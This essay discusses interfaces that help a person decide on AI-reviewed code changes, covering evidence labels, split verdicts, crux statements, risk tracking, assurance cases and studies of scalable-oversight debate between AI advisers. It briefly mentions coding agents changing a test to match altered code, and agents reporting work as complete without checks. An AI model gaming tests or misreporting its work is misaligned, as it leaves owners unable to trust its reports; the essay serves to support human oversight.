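| The code appears to pay a repeated request twice. Nobody has run it. | Structured | The lines that send the payment |
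| The coding agent reports that refunds are complete. | Testimony | The agent's closing message and work log |
| No reviewer has checked refunds in foreign currencies. | None | The requirement in the specification |

The second sentence of the first entry gives its limitation. If the interface showed only "All 14 refund tests pass" and put that second sentence behind a click, many owners would never see it. Most participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link.

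The details can open in three layers. The first contains the claims that affect the decision, with their conditions and gaps. The second contains the exact lines or test results, and the third contains the full record. An owner can then check one doubtful claim without reading the whole log, and someone investigating an incident months later can still find everything.

### What the owner still needs to read

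If a decision depends on a test, the owner needs to know what the test does. In his earlier essay on agentic review, Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because an agent may alter how a program behaves and then "fix" the test to match. Danjou likewise considers a generated test that nobody understands worse than no test. A test can be much quicker to read than the code it covers. A test for duplicate refunds might be ten lines long, and the owner only has to check whether it sends the same request twice and expects one payment.

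Osmani's two criteria, how hard a change is to check and how hard it is to undo, can help an owner decide how much more to read. A wording change on a help page is easy to check and undo, so a summary is enough. A mistake in the refund code could send money to people who won't return it, and the existing tests don't cover the main risk. The owner should therefore read the lines that determine whether the code sends a payment, even if they read nothing else.

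The owner may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as whether the accounts department still reverses duplicate payments. An interface can prompt the owner for anything outside the project that affects the decision, and pass the answer to the reviewers before their next check.

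## How should a split verdict be laid out?

Labelling each claim with its evidence shows the owner how well supported the claim is, but the reviewers of the refund change still disagree. Five of the seven found no problem, while the security agent and one of the three AI judges objected.

Suppose the judges disagree because the specification leaves open whether a customer can receive two partial refunds on one order. Two judges assumed this is allowed, and the third assumed it isn't. The owner faces two disputes, one about a fact (whether a repeated request pays twice) and one about what the shop wants.

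### Four layouts for the refund change

**A single merged verdict** might read "Approved with comments. Warning: a repeated request may be refunded twice." The owner can read this in seconds and learns about one risk, but doesn't learn that the judges disagreed or how strong the evidence is.

**A vote count**, such as "5 of 7 reviewers found no problem," shows that the reviewers disagree, but not what they disagree about or which of them considered repeated requests.

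**A table of claims against reviewers** shows who examined what:

| Claim | Tests | Static analyser | Correctness agent | Security agent | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary refund pays the right amount | Yes, tested | Not examined | No problem found | Not examined | No separate answer |
| A repeated request pays only once | Not tested | Not examined | No record of a check | No, from reading the code | No separate answer |
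| The change meets the specification | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Two yes, one no |

The second row makes it obvious that none of the five favourable results is evidence about repeated requests. But the table takes longer to read, and with 20 claims and seven reviewers it would have 140 cells, most of them showing only that a reviewer hadn't checked a claim.

**A statement of the crux** gives the specific question whose answer would settle each disagreement, with the evidence on each side:

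> **If the same refund request arrives twice, does the shop pay twice?**
>
> *Evidence that it does:* The security agent read the code and found that it sends the money without checking for an earlier payment. Nobody has tested this.
>
> *Evidence that it doesn't:* There is none. All 14 refund tests pass, but none repeats a request.
>
> *To settle it:* The attached test takes two minutes to run.
>
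> **Can a customer receive two partial refunds on one order?**
>
> The specification doesn't cover this. Two judges assumed yes and approved the change. One assumed no and rejected it.
>
> *To settle it:* This is your decision.

When the owner has ten minutes to decide, the crux should come first, with the table one click away. The owner can then run the test, answer the second question and still have time to read the lines that send the payment. With the other layouts, the owner first has to work out what to check. None of the studies discussed here compared the four layouts, so this recommendation is based on reasoning.

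The main weakness of organizing a split verdict around one question is that somebody has to choose the question. Suppose the coordinator asks whether a customer can press the refund button twice. The answer might be no, because the page disables the button, but an unreliable connection could still send the request twice. An owner who relied on that answer would approve the defect. One safeguard is to ask each reviewer beforehand which answer would change its verdict. If the security agent would object whatever the answer, the coordinator hasn't found the question that the disagreement depends on.

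### Can AI reviewers find the crux themselves?

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advisers are more useful to a judge when they look for the crux of their disagreement together than when they debate. In a standard debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge, usually weaker than the models, chooses between them. The more persuasive model can win even when it is wrong.

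Jiang and colleagues had two pairs of AI advisers answer very difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, from three benchmarks. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The study kept 620 cases in which the two advisers gave different answers and one was right. The judges were two small AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, rather than people.

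In the debates, each adviser defended its original answer for five rounds. In the collaborative version, each round had four steps:

1. Each adviser compares the two arguments and identifies the crux, which may be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question.
2. It reconsiders how likely each answer is to be right.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other adviser's.
4. It writes a new argument.

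The discussion ended when the advisers agreed or after five rounds. The judge then read the transcript and answered the question.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion of the crux | 62.1% |

A coin toss between the advisers' answers would have been right half the time, so the debates gave these judges no useful help. Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, advisers and judge. One adviser in each pair was right more often than the other, which might have explained the gain, but collaboration still did better in 11 of 12 combinations after Jiang and colleagues balanced the cases.

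Having judges read a discussion between two AI advisers didn't always beat simpler methods. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right about 38% of the time when they read discussions between GPT-4o and Claude, compared with 57% when they read separate arguments. Always following the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy overall, but a judge wouldn't normally know in advance which adviser was more accurate.

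The judges also rarely had a disagreement to settle. The advisers reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of those. More than a third of the shared answers were wrong. The experiment therefore mainly measured how often two advisers reach the right answer through discussion. It provides almost no evidence about whether a judge can make good use of an open crux, because the judge saw only 12 of them.

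The advisers' confidence ratings of high, medium or low would not have helped much either. Judging by the published error scores, the advisers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The results only partly apply to human owners. Collaboration helped the weakest judges most. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better on average with collaboration than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate. An owner who knows the software may be more like the stronger judges and learn something from the disagreement itself. Each question also had one correct answer, unlike a dispute about partial refunds, and the method assumes that the advisers are honest.

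Reviewers can still reasonably look for the crux of their disagreement before they call on the owner, as long as the interface keeps their original verdicts and shows why any of them changed. Suppose the security agent withdraws its warning because the correctness agent argues that the payment company rejects duplicates. If neither agent has tested that claim, the risk remains even though they now agree.

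### What the public paper on Iraq left out

US intelligence agencies have long had to report disagreement to readers with little time. Their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, can include the views of agencies that dissent. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), from the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, contains three such dissents:

- **The State Department's intelligence bureau** did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Its argument comes at the end, but the opening paragraph directs readers to it, immediately after the claim that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.
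- **The Energy Department** agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme but thought that the aluminium tubes it was trying to buy were probably for something else. This dissent is in brackets beside the majority's claim about the tubes.
- **The Air Force's intelligence director** disagreed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The new drone's small size suggested reconnaissance.

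The State Department's bureau also identified the tubes as central to the case that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and explained why it thought they were for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and the unusually small effort it had made to hide the purchases. The bureau said it was relying on the Energy Department's technical experts, so readers could see that the two dissents about the tubes were not independent.

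The same month, the government published an unclassified version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its key judgments are often close to the classified ones, but with important changes:

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Two named agencies doubt that they are for centrifuges, and one gives detailed reasons | Most specialists think they are for centrifuges, but "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
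| Drones | The Air Force disagrees about their main purpose and gives a reason | "Most analysts" think one is probably meant to deliver biological weapons |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Hidden programmes | The agencies judge that they are seeing only part of Iraq's efforts | Iraq hides large parts of its efforts |

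The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two versions and found that the public one presented uncertain judgments as facts. For example, it dropped the words "We judge" before the claim that Iraq had biological weapons agents. The public version did reveal a disagreement about the tubes with the words "some believe", so Carnegie slightly overstated the omission when it wrote that there was no reference to the agencies' dissents. But readers couldn't learn who disagreed or why, so they couldn't judge whether the minority might be right.

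After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets, so the dissent had pointed to a serious error. They also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The key judgments contain no dissent from the claim that Iraq had them, so readers got no warning of that error. A good layout also doesn't ensure that dissent affects the decision, since officials who could read the classified version had the objections before the war.

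A coordinator can drop names, reasons and qualifications when it shortens reviewers' findings. An appendix published by the Parliament of Australia reprints the classified key judgments and marks the words that the public version left out. A review interface could similarly let the owner compare the coordinator's report with the original findings, and highlight what is missing.

### Separate ratings for evidence and agreement

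The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, separates evidence from agreement. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90%.

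Reporting agreement separately from evidence would help with AI reviewers, which can easily agree without having checked anything. If all seven reviewers read the refund code and thought it safe but nobody ran it, the result would be high agreement on limited evidence. If a test then produced two payments, the evidence would be robust even if six reviewers still thought the code safe. A single "confidence" score could hide this difference. The IPCC's scales are designed for whole bodies of research, so for one code change, naming the evidence ("read the code", "ran a test") is clearer than grading it.

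Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, puts its main results in a summary-of-findings table. Each row covers an outcome that matters to patients, such as death or a side effect. The columns give the risk with and without the treatment, the number of studies and participants, and the certainty of the evidence.

Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman tested these tables in two small randomised trials, published in 2010. In one, 33 people at a Cochrane meeting received a review with or without the table. On one question about the results, 93% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. The group with the table also found key information faster, in an average of 90 seconds compared with four minutes. The trial did not measure whether people made better decisions, and its participants already knew Cochrane's work.

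The design is useful to an owner because its rows are outcomes, not studies. A table of reviewers' findings should likewise have a row for each thing that could go wrong, such as a duplicate payment, rather than for each reviewer.

### Disputes that experts could and couldn't resolve

Medical experts who label patient data often resolve disagreements through *adjudication*, reviewing disputed cases together. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, built an online system for this and studied 36 sleep technologists. The technologists worked in panels of three and assigned each 30-second window of a sleep recording to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep.

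The experts first worked alone. They then took turns reviewing every window their panel had disagreed on, and could see the others' votes and reasons. To submit a decision, an expert had to cite a rule from the official guidelines and mark how fully the recording showed each feature the rule requires, and could also add a comment. In an earlier prototype, some experts changed their answers without reading the discussion, so the final version opened it automatically.

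The experts disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. After each expert had taken one turn at reviewing, 1,667 of those disputes (37%) remained. Disagreement about specific features, above all whether the recording showed slow brain waves, was the best predictor of whether a dispute would last, ahead of differences in the experts' backgrounds. This result is partly circular, because someone who still prefers a different sleep stage will naturally cite different features. Even so, it supports asking reviewers which observation they dispute as well as which verdict they prefer.

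Some experts disagreed because they were viewing the data with different display settings. In early meetings, changing the settings sometimes produced agreement without further argument. In the main study, panels whose members used different frequency filters disagreed more often and resolved fewer disputes. Code review agents may similarly disagree because they examined different versions of a change, so an interface should compare the versions before it presents their findings as a conflict.

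The experts thought adjudication made the results more trustworthy. But the study had no comparison group and no independent record of the correct sleep stages, so we can't tell whether the agreed labels were more accurate. An expert who reviews last may simply give in. One participant thought truly subjective cases should be labelled subjective. An interface can do the same by leaving a dispute open when nobody can settle it.

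### Which disagreements need more people?

A team can't send every disagreement to a panel. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps volunteer Reddit moderators decide which cases need a panel. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote on a comment. The tool recommends a panel when the model predicts that the team will split, or that at least 80% of moderators will disagree with a decision one of them has just made. Panel members can't see which way others voted until they have cast their own votes.

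Koshy and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing which cases should get a second opinion, using comments that five people had already rated for toxicity. They began with one person's decision, added a second for the chosen cases, and added a third if the first two disagreed. They then measured how often the result matched the majority of all five.

Sending the cases with the closest predicted splits to a panel did not seem to improve that match, because a small panel is only slightly more likely than one moderator to side with a narrow majority. If 60% of moderators would remove a comment, one randomly chosen moderator sides with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so about 65% of the time.

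Choosing cases where the predicted majority opposed the first moderator's decision worked much better. If 90% of moderators would remove a comment that the first moderator kept, two more moderators will reverse the decision 81% of the time. In the simulation, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. In a smaller test with a real Reddit rule, this required sending about 60% of cases.

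Six moderators also tried the interface while thinking aloud. Most considered starting a panel when the model disagreed with them, and fewer did so when it predicted a split. Four took the model's agreement as a reason not to start one. That saves time, but as with any reassuring display, moderators may trust it when it is wrong.

Based on the simulation, an interface could ask owners for a provisional decision and then show them the best unresolved objection to it. An owner about to approve the refund change would see the question about duplicate payments, while one about to reject it might learn that a test had already ruled the problem out. None of these studies tested this with owners of AI-reviewed work.

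A panel is also the wrong remedy for some disputes. Koshy and colleagues treated the majority's view as correct because moderation has no external answer to check against. A test can settle whether the shop pays twice, but the rule for partial refunds is more like a moderation rule. The people responsible for refunds can decide it once and add the answer to the specification, which prevents the same dispute on later changes.

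### Order, wording and names

**Order.** The first question should be the one whose answer is most likely to change the decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out how to choose which parts of an AI assessment a person should check. In a simple linear model, if the remaining uncertainties are independent, the value of checking a point is

(weight of the point in the decision)² × (variance that remains after the AI assessment)

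A point that is important but almost certain therefore ranks low, as does one that is uncertain but trivial. Tan and colleagues applied their method to about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. They report that it predicted final review scores about as well as with full human reviews, using only 20–30% of the human input. The method predicts the scores people gave and doesn't test whether those scores were right. An owner's interface can rank questions by importance and uncertainty without the formula, and put quick checks first when two questions are about equally important.

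The crux should be worded as a question the owner can answer, such as "Does the shop pay twice?", not as a topic such as "Payment safety concerns". The verbs should show whether each reviewer ran the code, read it or made an assumption. "Some reviewers believe" has the same fault as the public paper on Iraq, because it reports a disagreement without giving the owner a way to assess it. If one side has no evidence, the interface should show that instead of adding an argument for balance. These rules follow from the examples, but no experiment here tested them.

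Schaekermann and colleagues hid the sleep experts' identities because the most dominant people and those who seemed most expert had too much influence in early meetings. But removing the agencies' names from the Iraq paper hid that technical specialists were among the doubters. The cases differ because the sleep experts all had similar jobs, while the intelligence agencies had different expertise.

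The first screen should therefore give each AI reviewer's role ("security agent") and, if the team has measured it, that reviewer's record on similar findings. The model's name can appear after a click, since a famous brand might impress the owner more than the evidence does. But if two reviewers appear to confirm each other and run on the same model, the first screen should show that they share a model. Of these points, only the influence of status has direct support, which comes from observing three technologists.

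The first screen should not show how many reviewers agree. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, visible agreement made people follow wrong advice as well as right advice. A safer way to reassure the owner is to state what a check established, for example "A test sent the same request twice and the shop paid once." The full set of verdicts can stay in the table.

**Reviewers that never looked.** The table needs labels that distinguish a real pass from each kind of missing check:

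| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Checked, no problem found | The record shows what the reviewer tried |
| Checked, problem found | The reviewer reports a specific problem |
| Not examined | The point was outside the reviewer's task, or it skipped the file |
| Did not finish | The run crashed or timed out |
| No record | The reviewer passed the change, but nothing shows whether it considered this point |

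Only "Checked, no problem found" should count as evidence that the code is safe, and it should link to the record of the check. A general approval should default to "No record". The case for these labels rests on reasoning, and an experiment is needed to find out whether owners in a hurry notice the difference between "No record" and a pass.

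## How should unresolved risks be shown and tracked?

Unlike a disagreement, which at least one reviewer has raised, an open risk may not appear in any review. All seven reviewers could approve the refund change without anyone having checked refunds in foreign currencies, and the owner would see unanimous approval.

Outside reviewers sometimes find risks that no one inside a project has examined. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) mentions an external review that found a missile defence system was vulnerable to an accidental launch. According to someone involved, the reviewers found this partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

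An interface needs a list of risks as well as a list of findings. The list can start with one entry for each requirement and one for each kind of harm the team has seen before. Each entry is marked "not examined" until somebody produces evidence.

### What states can a risk be in?

| State | Meaning | What moves a risk into it |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | Nobody has looked, or the check didn't run | The starting point, and the fallback when a change makes old evidence obsolete |
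| Suspected | Someone has a specific reason to expect harm | A reviewer's reading of the code, or an unclear test result |
| Confirmed | A check has shown that the harm can happen | A repeatable failure that this change causes |
| Ruled out | A check has shown that the harm can't happen under stated conditions | A proof, or a pass on a test that would have exposed the flaw |
| Accepted | A named person has decided to live with the risk | That person's decision, with a reason |
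| Deferred | A named person has postponed the decision until a date | That person's decision, with the date and any temporary safeguard |

A risk is open if it is suspected, deferred or unexamined. A confirmed risk is no longer open in this sense, but someone still needs to fix or accept it.

The interface should keep what a person decided about a risk ("accepted" or "deferred") in a separate field from what people know about it (the other states), because a risk can be both suspected and accepted. If "accepted" overwrites "suspected", nobody can tell later whether the team found out if the shop paid twice.

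Confirming a risk is usually easier than ruling it out. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a failed test was much better evidence of a defect than a passed test was of correct code. But a failed test is evidence of a defect in a change only if the change caused the failure. During development of their system, an unrelated execution error led the AI reviewer to reject four of five correct patches.

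A pass means little unless the test could have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The 14 refund tests never repeat a request, so they would pass whether or not the shop pays twice. For the claim that it pays only once, a equals b and the measure is 0. A test that sends the same request twice might pass 99% of the time if the code is safe and 5% of the time if it isn't, which gives 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements to exact figures, but the question is useful without any numbers. A developer can answer it by running the test on a version known to have the flaw and seeing whether it fails.

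### What goes wrong when everything looks green?

The labels suggested for split verdicts distinguish a pass from a check that a reviewer skipped or didn't finish. Uncertainty also needs its own label, because each result calls for a different response. If a reviewer skipped a check, the owner has to decide whether to request it. If a reviewer crashed, the check needs to be run again, and if a reviewer was uncertain, it may need more information.

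Some systems make these cases hard to tell apart. Anthropic's review service adds an entry to GitHub's list of automated checks. The entry always ends with the status "neutral" so that it never blocks a merge. The status is the same whether the review found nothing, found a serious bug, crashed or timed out. The entry's title shows an error or a timeout, but an owner or program that checks only the status will miss it. A failed review doesn't restart by itself, and GitHub's "Re-run" button doesn't restart it.

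Teams can also set the service to review each pull request only once, when it opens. Later versions then get no automatic review, so an early result of "no issues" may not apply to the code awaiting approval.

Suppose a reviewer finishes on 900 small changes, 20 of which are defective, and times out on 100 large ones, 10 of which are defective. It flags 16 of the 20 defective small changes and raises no false alarms. If a timeout looks like a pass, the owner sees 984 changes marked green, 14 of which are defective, and the reviewer never finished examining 10 of those 14. The owner can't tell the real passes from the timeouts, even though about 0.5% of the real passes are defective, compared with 10% of the timeouts.

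Treating uncertainty as a pass can be just as misleading. Guo and colleagues gave AI reviewers 137 submissions in which the coding agent had changed no code. With only the empty change as input, GPT-4.1 returned "uncertain" for 126 of them. An interface that coloured "uncertain" green would have shown nearly all of these submissions as fine.

Only "Checked, no problem found" should therefore be green, and only for the version the reviewer checked. Colours can't replace the written labels, since some people can't distinguish red from green. Each of the other labels should also give the next step, as in "Timed out after 20 minutes. Run again."

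### Do severity-by-likelihood grids put risks in the right order?

A team with many open risks usually decides which to deal with first by using a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The colour of each cell, often green, yellow or red, sets the priority.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

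*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox's work. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The risk matrix rates the first leak as medium risk because a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, and the second as high risk because a 10-pound spill counts as marginal or critical. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, so the matrix gives the higher rating to the leak that spills less than a fifth as much fuel.

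This example measures harm by total weight. If small spills did no lasting damage, the grid's order could be right.

Choosing the colours more carefully doesn't remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid satisfies a few basic rules, one of which is that every red risk must be larger than every green one. In that scheme, every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity is green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the rest are yellow.

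Suppose each axis has three equal bands, and severity runs from zero to $10,000. A 30% chance of losing $9,500 falls in a green cell, while a 35% chance of losing $3,500 falls in a yellow one. The expected losses are $2,850 and $1,225, so the grid again ranks the larger risk lower. Some such errors are unavoidable because risks with equal expected loss lie along a curve, while the cells have straight edges.

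According to Cox, ranking risks with a grid can be worse than ordering them at random when the likely risks are minor and the serious ones are unlikely. This may often be the case in mature software, since developers have usually fixed the bugs that were both common and serious.

Talbot (2017), who helped build a risk-assessment platform, accepts Cox's criticisms in *What's right with risk matrices?* but still defends the matrices. He argues that no tool can rank every pair of risks correctly, and that a matrix is meant to sort risks into rough groups and start a discussion. He thinks most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix alone, without clear definitions or a separate look at costs and benefits. In a later article, he adds that testing a matrix apart from its inputs doesn't reflect how people use it.

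Talbot's defence of the grid makes sense for a workshop where people have time to argue about each rating, but an owner with ten minutes may see only the colour. The colour alone isn't enough to decide whether to act. In Talbot's own example of a leaking kitchen pipe, the grid rates the risk of a minor injury as low, but calling a plumber would be cheap and worthwhile.

People also find grids hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, people who saw a standard grid correctly answered 7.6 of 18 questions comparing flood risks on average, and people who read a short text answered 7.2, which was not a significant difference. In the second, the researchers replaced the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 to show that each level was five times the one before. The average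 score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The new labels helped both grid and text readers, so the numbers seem to have mattered more than the picture.

An interface for owners can show the estimated chance and loss as numbers instead of using the grid. It can give a range when the estimates are rough and put the most valuable checks first. Risks that nobody has examined need a separate list, because placing them on a grid would mean inventing a likelihood.

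### How do assurance cases record doubts?

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers and regulators use assurance cases for products such as medical devices. The main claim, for example "This refund change is safe to merge", sits at the top. Smaller claims that together imply it sit below, and the evidence for them sits at the bottom. One smaller claim might be that a repeated request triggers only one refund. Another should be that the list of risks covers everything that could go seriously wrong, a claim that a plain list of findings leaves out.

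A *defeater* is a reason why a claim may fail. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, distinguishes defeaters that weaken the evidence from those that contradict the claim. For example, if none of the tests repeats a request, that weakens the evidence that the refund code is safe, while a test that produces two payments contradicts the claim.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that tracks doubts about an argument, called *defeaters*. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody has investigated it, the software marks that part and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, as *unsupported*. If the doubt proves correct, the team has to change the system or the argument, unless the flaw is insignificant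 and the team can justify accepting it as a *residual risk*. If the doubt proves wrong, the team can keep the investigation on file for the next person who has the same doubt.

A finished case can still contain doubts, but Bloomfield and Rushby require that people know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them. An owner's interface could apply the same rule by not displaying "Ready to merge" while a necessary claim is unexamined. But an AI reviewer that produces dozens of vague doubts could then hold up every change. A team could limit this by letting only specific doubts block a merge and queueing the vague ones for investigation.

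A progress count is a poor substitute for this rule. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that counts resolved defeaters out of the total. A count of nine out of ten sounds reassuring even though the unresolved defeater could be the double refund.

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a new AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They took one small fragment of the argument, with seven parts that all had to hold, and asked how sure a developer would need to be of each part to be 95% sure of the whole. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each must have a probability p for which

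p⁷ = 0.95

This gives about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level for claims about future events. Several independent lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach, but their calculation didn't include any.

By the same arithmetic, a review summary that lists seven independent claims, each 95% certain, has only about a 70% chance of being entirely true.

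Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use, because it ignores how the claims support each other. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they use probability mainly to compare costs with confidence and to find weak parts of an argument. The main tests of a case are still its logic and the search for doubts.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for recording a doubt, based on a review of 46 papers. The form covers which claim the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what the team has done about it. It also covers assumptions and any risk that remains after a fix.

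One of their cards concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that more sensors make detection more reliable. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone could alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it, and in two of eight test flights it took evasive action too late. The card describes a partial remedy and notes that it isn't available on every model and that the drone could still miss an aircraft.

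Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to check. They also warn that a team could fill its cards with minor doubts and leave out the serious ones.

### When should an accepted or deferred risk come back?

Many static analysers let programmers suppress a warning with a comment beside the line of code. If the comment gives a reason, such as "The payment company rejects duplicates", the next person can check whether it is still true. Without a reason, they can't tell whether the decision was careful. The comment also stays in the code until somebody removes it, so the warning can remain suppressed after the reason stops being true.

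Industrial alarm systems let an operator *shelve* an alarm, for example while a technician repairs a faulty sensor, and bring it back after a set time. A deferred risk should also come back on a set date, even if everyone has forgotten it. Its entry should specify what happens if nobody responds by then, such as switching the new feature off. The entry should also show how many times people have extended the date, because after a fifth extension the team has in effect accepted the risk without anyone having decided to.

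Someone with authority over the possible harm should decide whether to accept a risk, and that person may not be the developer. In Cloudflare's system, a developer can close a finding by replying "acknowledged". If the finding involves a risk to customers' money, an interface could treat that reply as a request to accept the risk and send it to the person in charge of payments. An AI agent can recommend accepting a risk, but it can't be held responsible for the result.

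A risk should also be reopened when the evidence no longer fits the current work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges whether test results are correct. A team has checked this program thoroughly, but only against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, those checks don't show whether the program can judge results correctly under the new ones.

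Each risk entry should list the code, tests and outside facts it depends on. If every edit reopened every risk, owners would get repeated warnings like those that clinicians tend to dismiss. When the listed code changes, the system can rerun the listed tests and reopen the risk only if a test fails or can't run. A program can't detect changes in some outside facts, such as how the accounts department works, so entries that rely on them also need a date for someone to check them again.

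### The refund risk, written out in full

This is how the entry for the double refund might look when the owner first opens it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | If the same refund request arrives twice, the shop pays the customer twice. |
| What we know | **Suspected.** The security agent read the code and found no check for an earlier payment. Nobody has run it. |
| Decision | None yet. The change can't merge without one. |
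| Other checks | All 14 refund tests pass, but none repeats a request. The static analyser doesn't look for this problem. There is no record that the correctness agent considered it. |
| Estimated chance | 61%. Of the security agent's last 18 warnings, 11 were real. |
| Estimated loss | $2,000 if it happens, or $1,220 on average. |
| Assumption | The payment company doesn't reject duplicate payments. Nobody has asked. |
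| To settle it | Run the attached test, which takes two minutes. It sends one request twice and expects one payment. |
| Limit of the test | It sends the requests one after the other, not at the same moment. |
| Who can accept or defer it | Ruth Adler, head of payments |
| Version | Third version of the change |
| Reopen if | The payment code or the test changes and the test then fails or can't run, or the payment company changes how it handles duplicates. |
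| Next review | June 1, 2027, even if nothing has changed |
| History | December 7, 10:04: raised by the security agent |

The owner runs the test and the shop pays twice, so the risk's status changes to "confirmed". The coding agent adds a check for earlier payments, and the test that failed on the third version passes on the fourth. The status changes to "ruled out for requests that arrive one after the other", with links to both test results.

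The risk from simultaneous requests gets a separate entry, marked "not examined". Adler defers that risk until December 18 and has the team keep the new refund feature off for customers until then. The owner can merge the change the same day, with the risk still recorded as unresolved.

In March, another developer edits the payment code, and the system tries to rerun the test. The test crashes before it sends a request, so the original entry goes back to "not examined" and returns to the owner's list.

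## How can one test whether such an interface improves decisions?

A team that builds one of the layouts suggested for split verdicts or open risks still has to find out whether owners make better decisions with it. The easiest things to measure, such as whether owners like the display, are weak evidence of better decisions.

### Why satisfaction, confidence and speed mislead

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a hidden defect that the checks missed in two. People resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they still rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

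They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. Even so, a display that halves the average time may do so by discouraging the checks that find defects.

An interface can also raise people's confidence without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary record and four using a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. With the new display, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, and the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point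 scale.

The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain in accuracy came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display. Completion times or questionnaire responses alone would have favoured the new display, even though people caught no more errors with it.

Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure, since participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment preferred the less effective of two prompts. A higher trust rating is an improvement only if owners previously trusted the reviewers too little.

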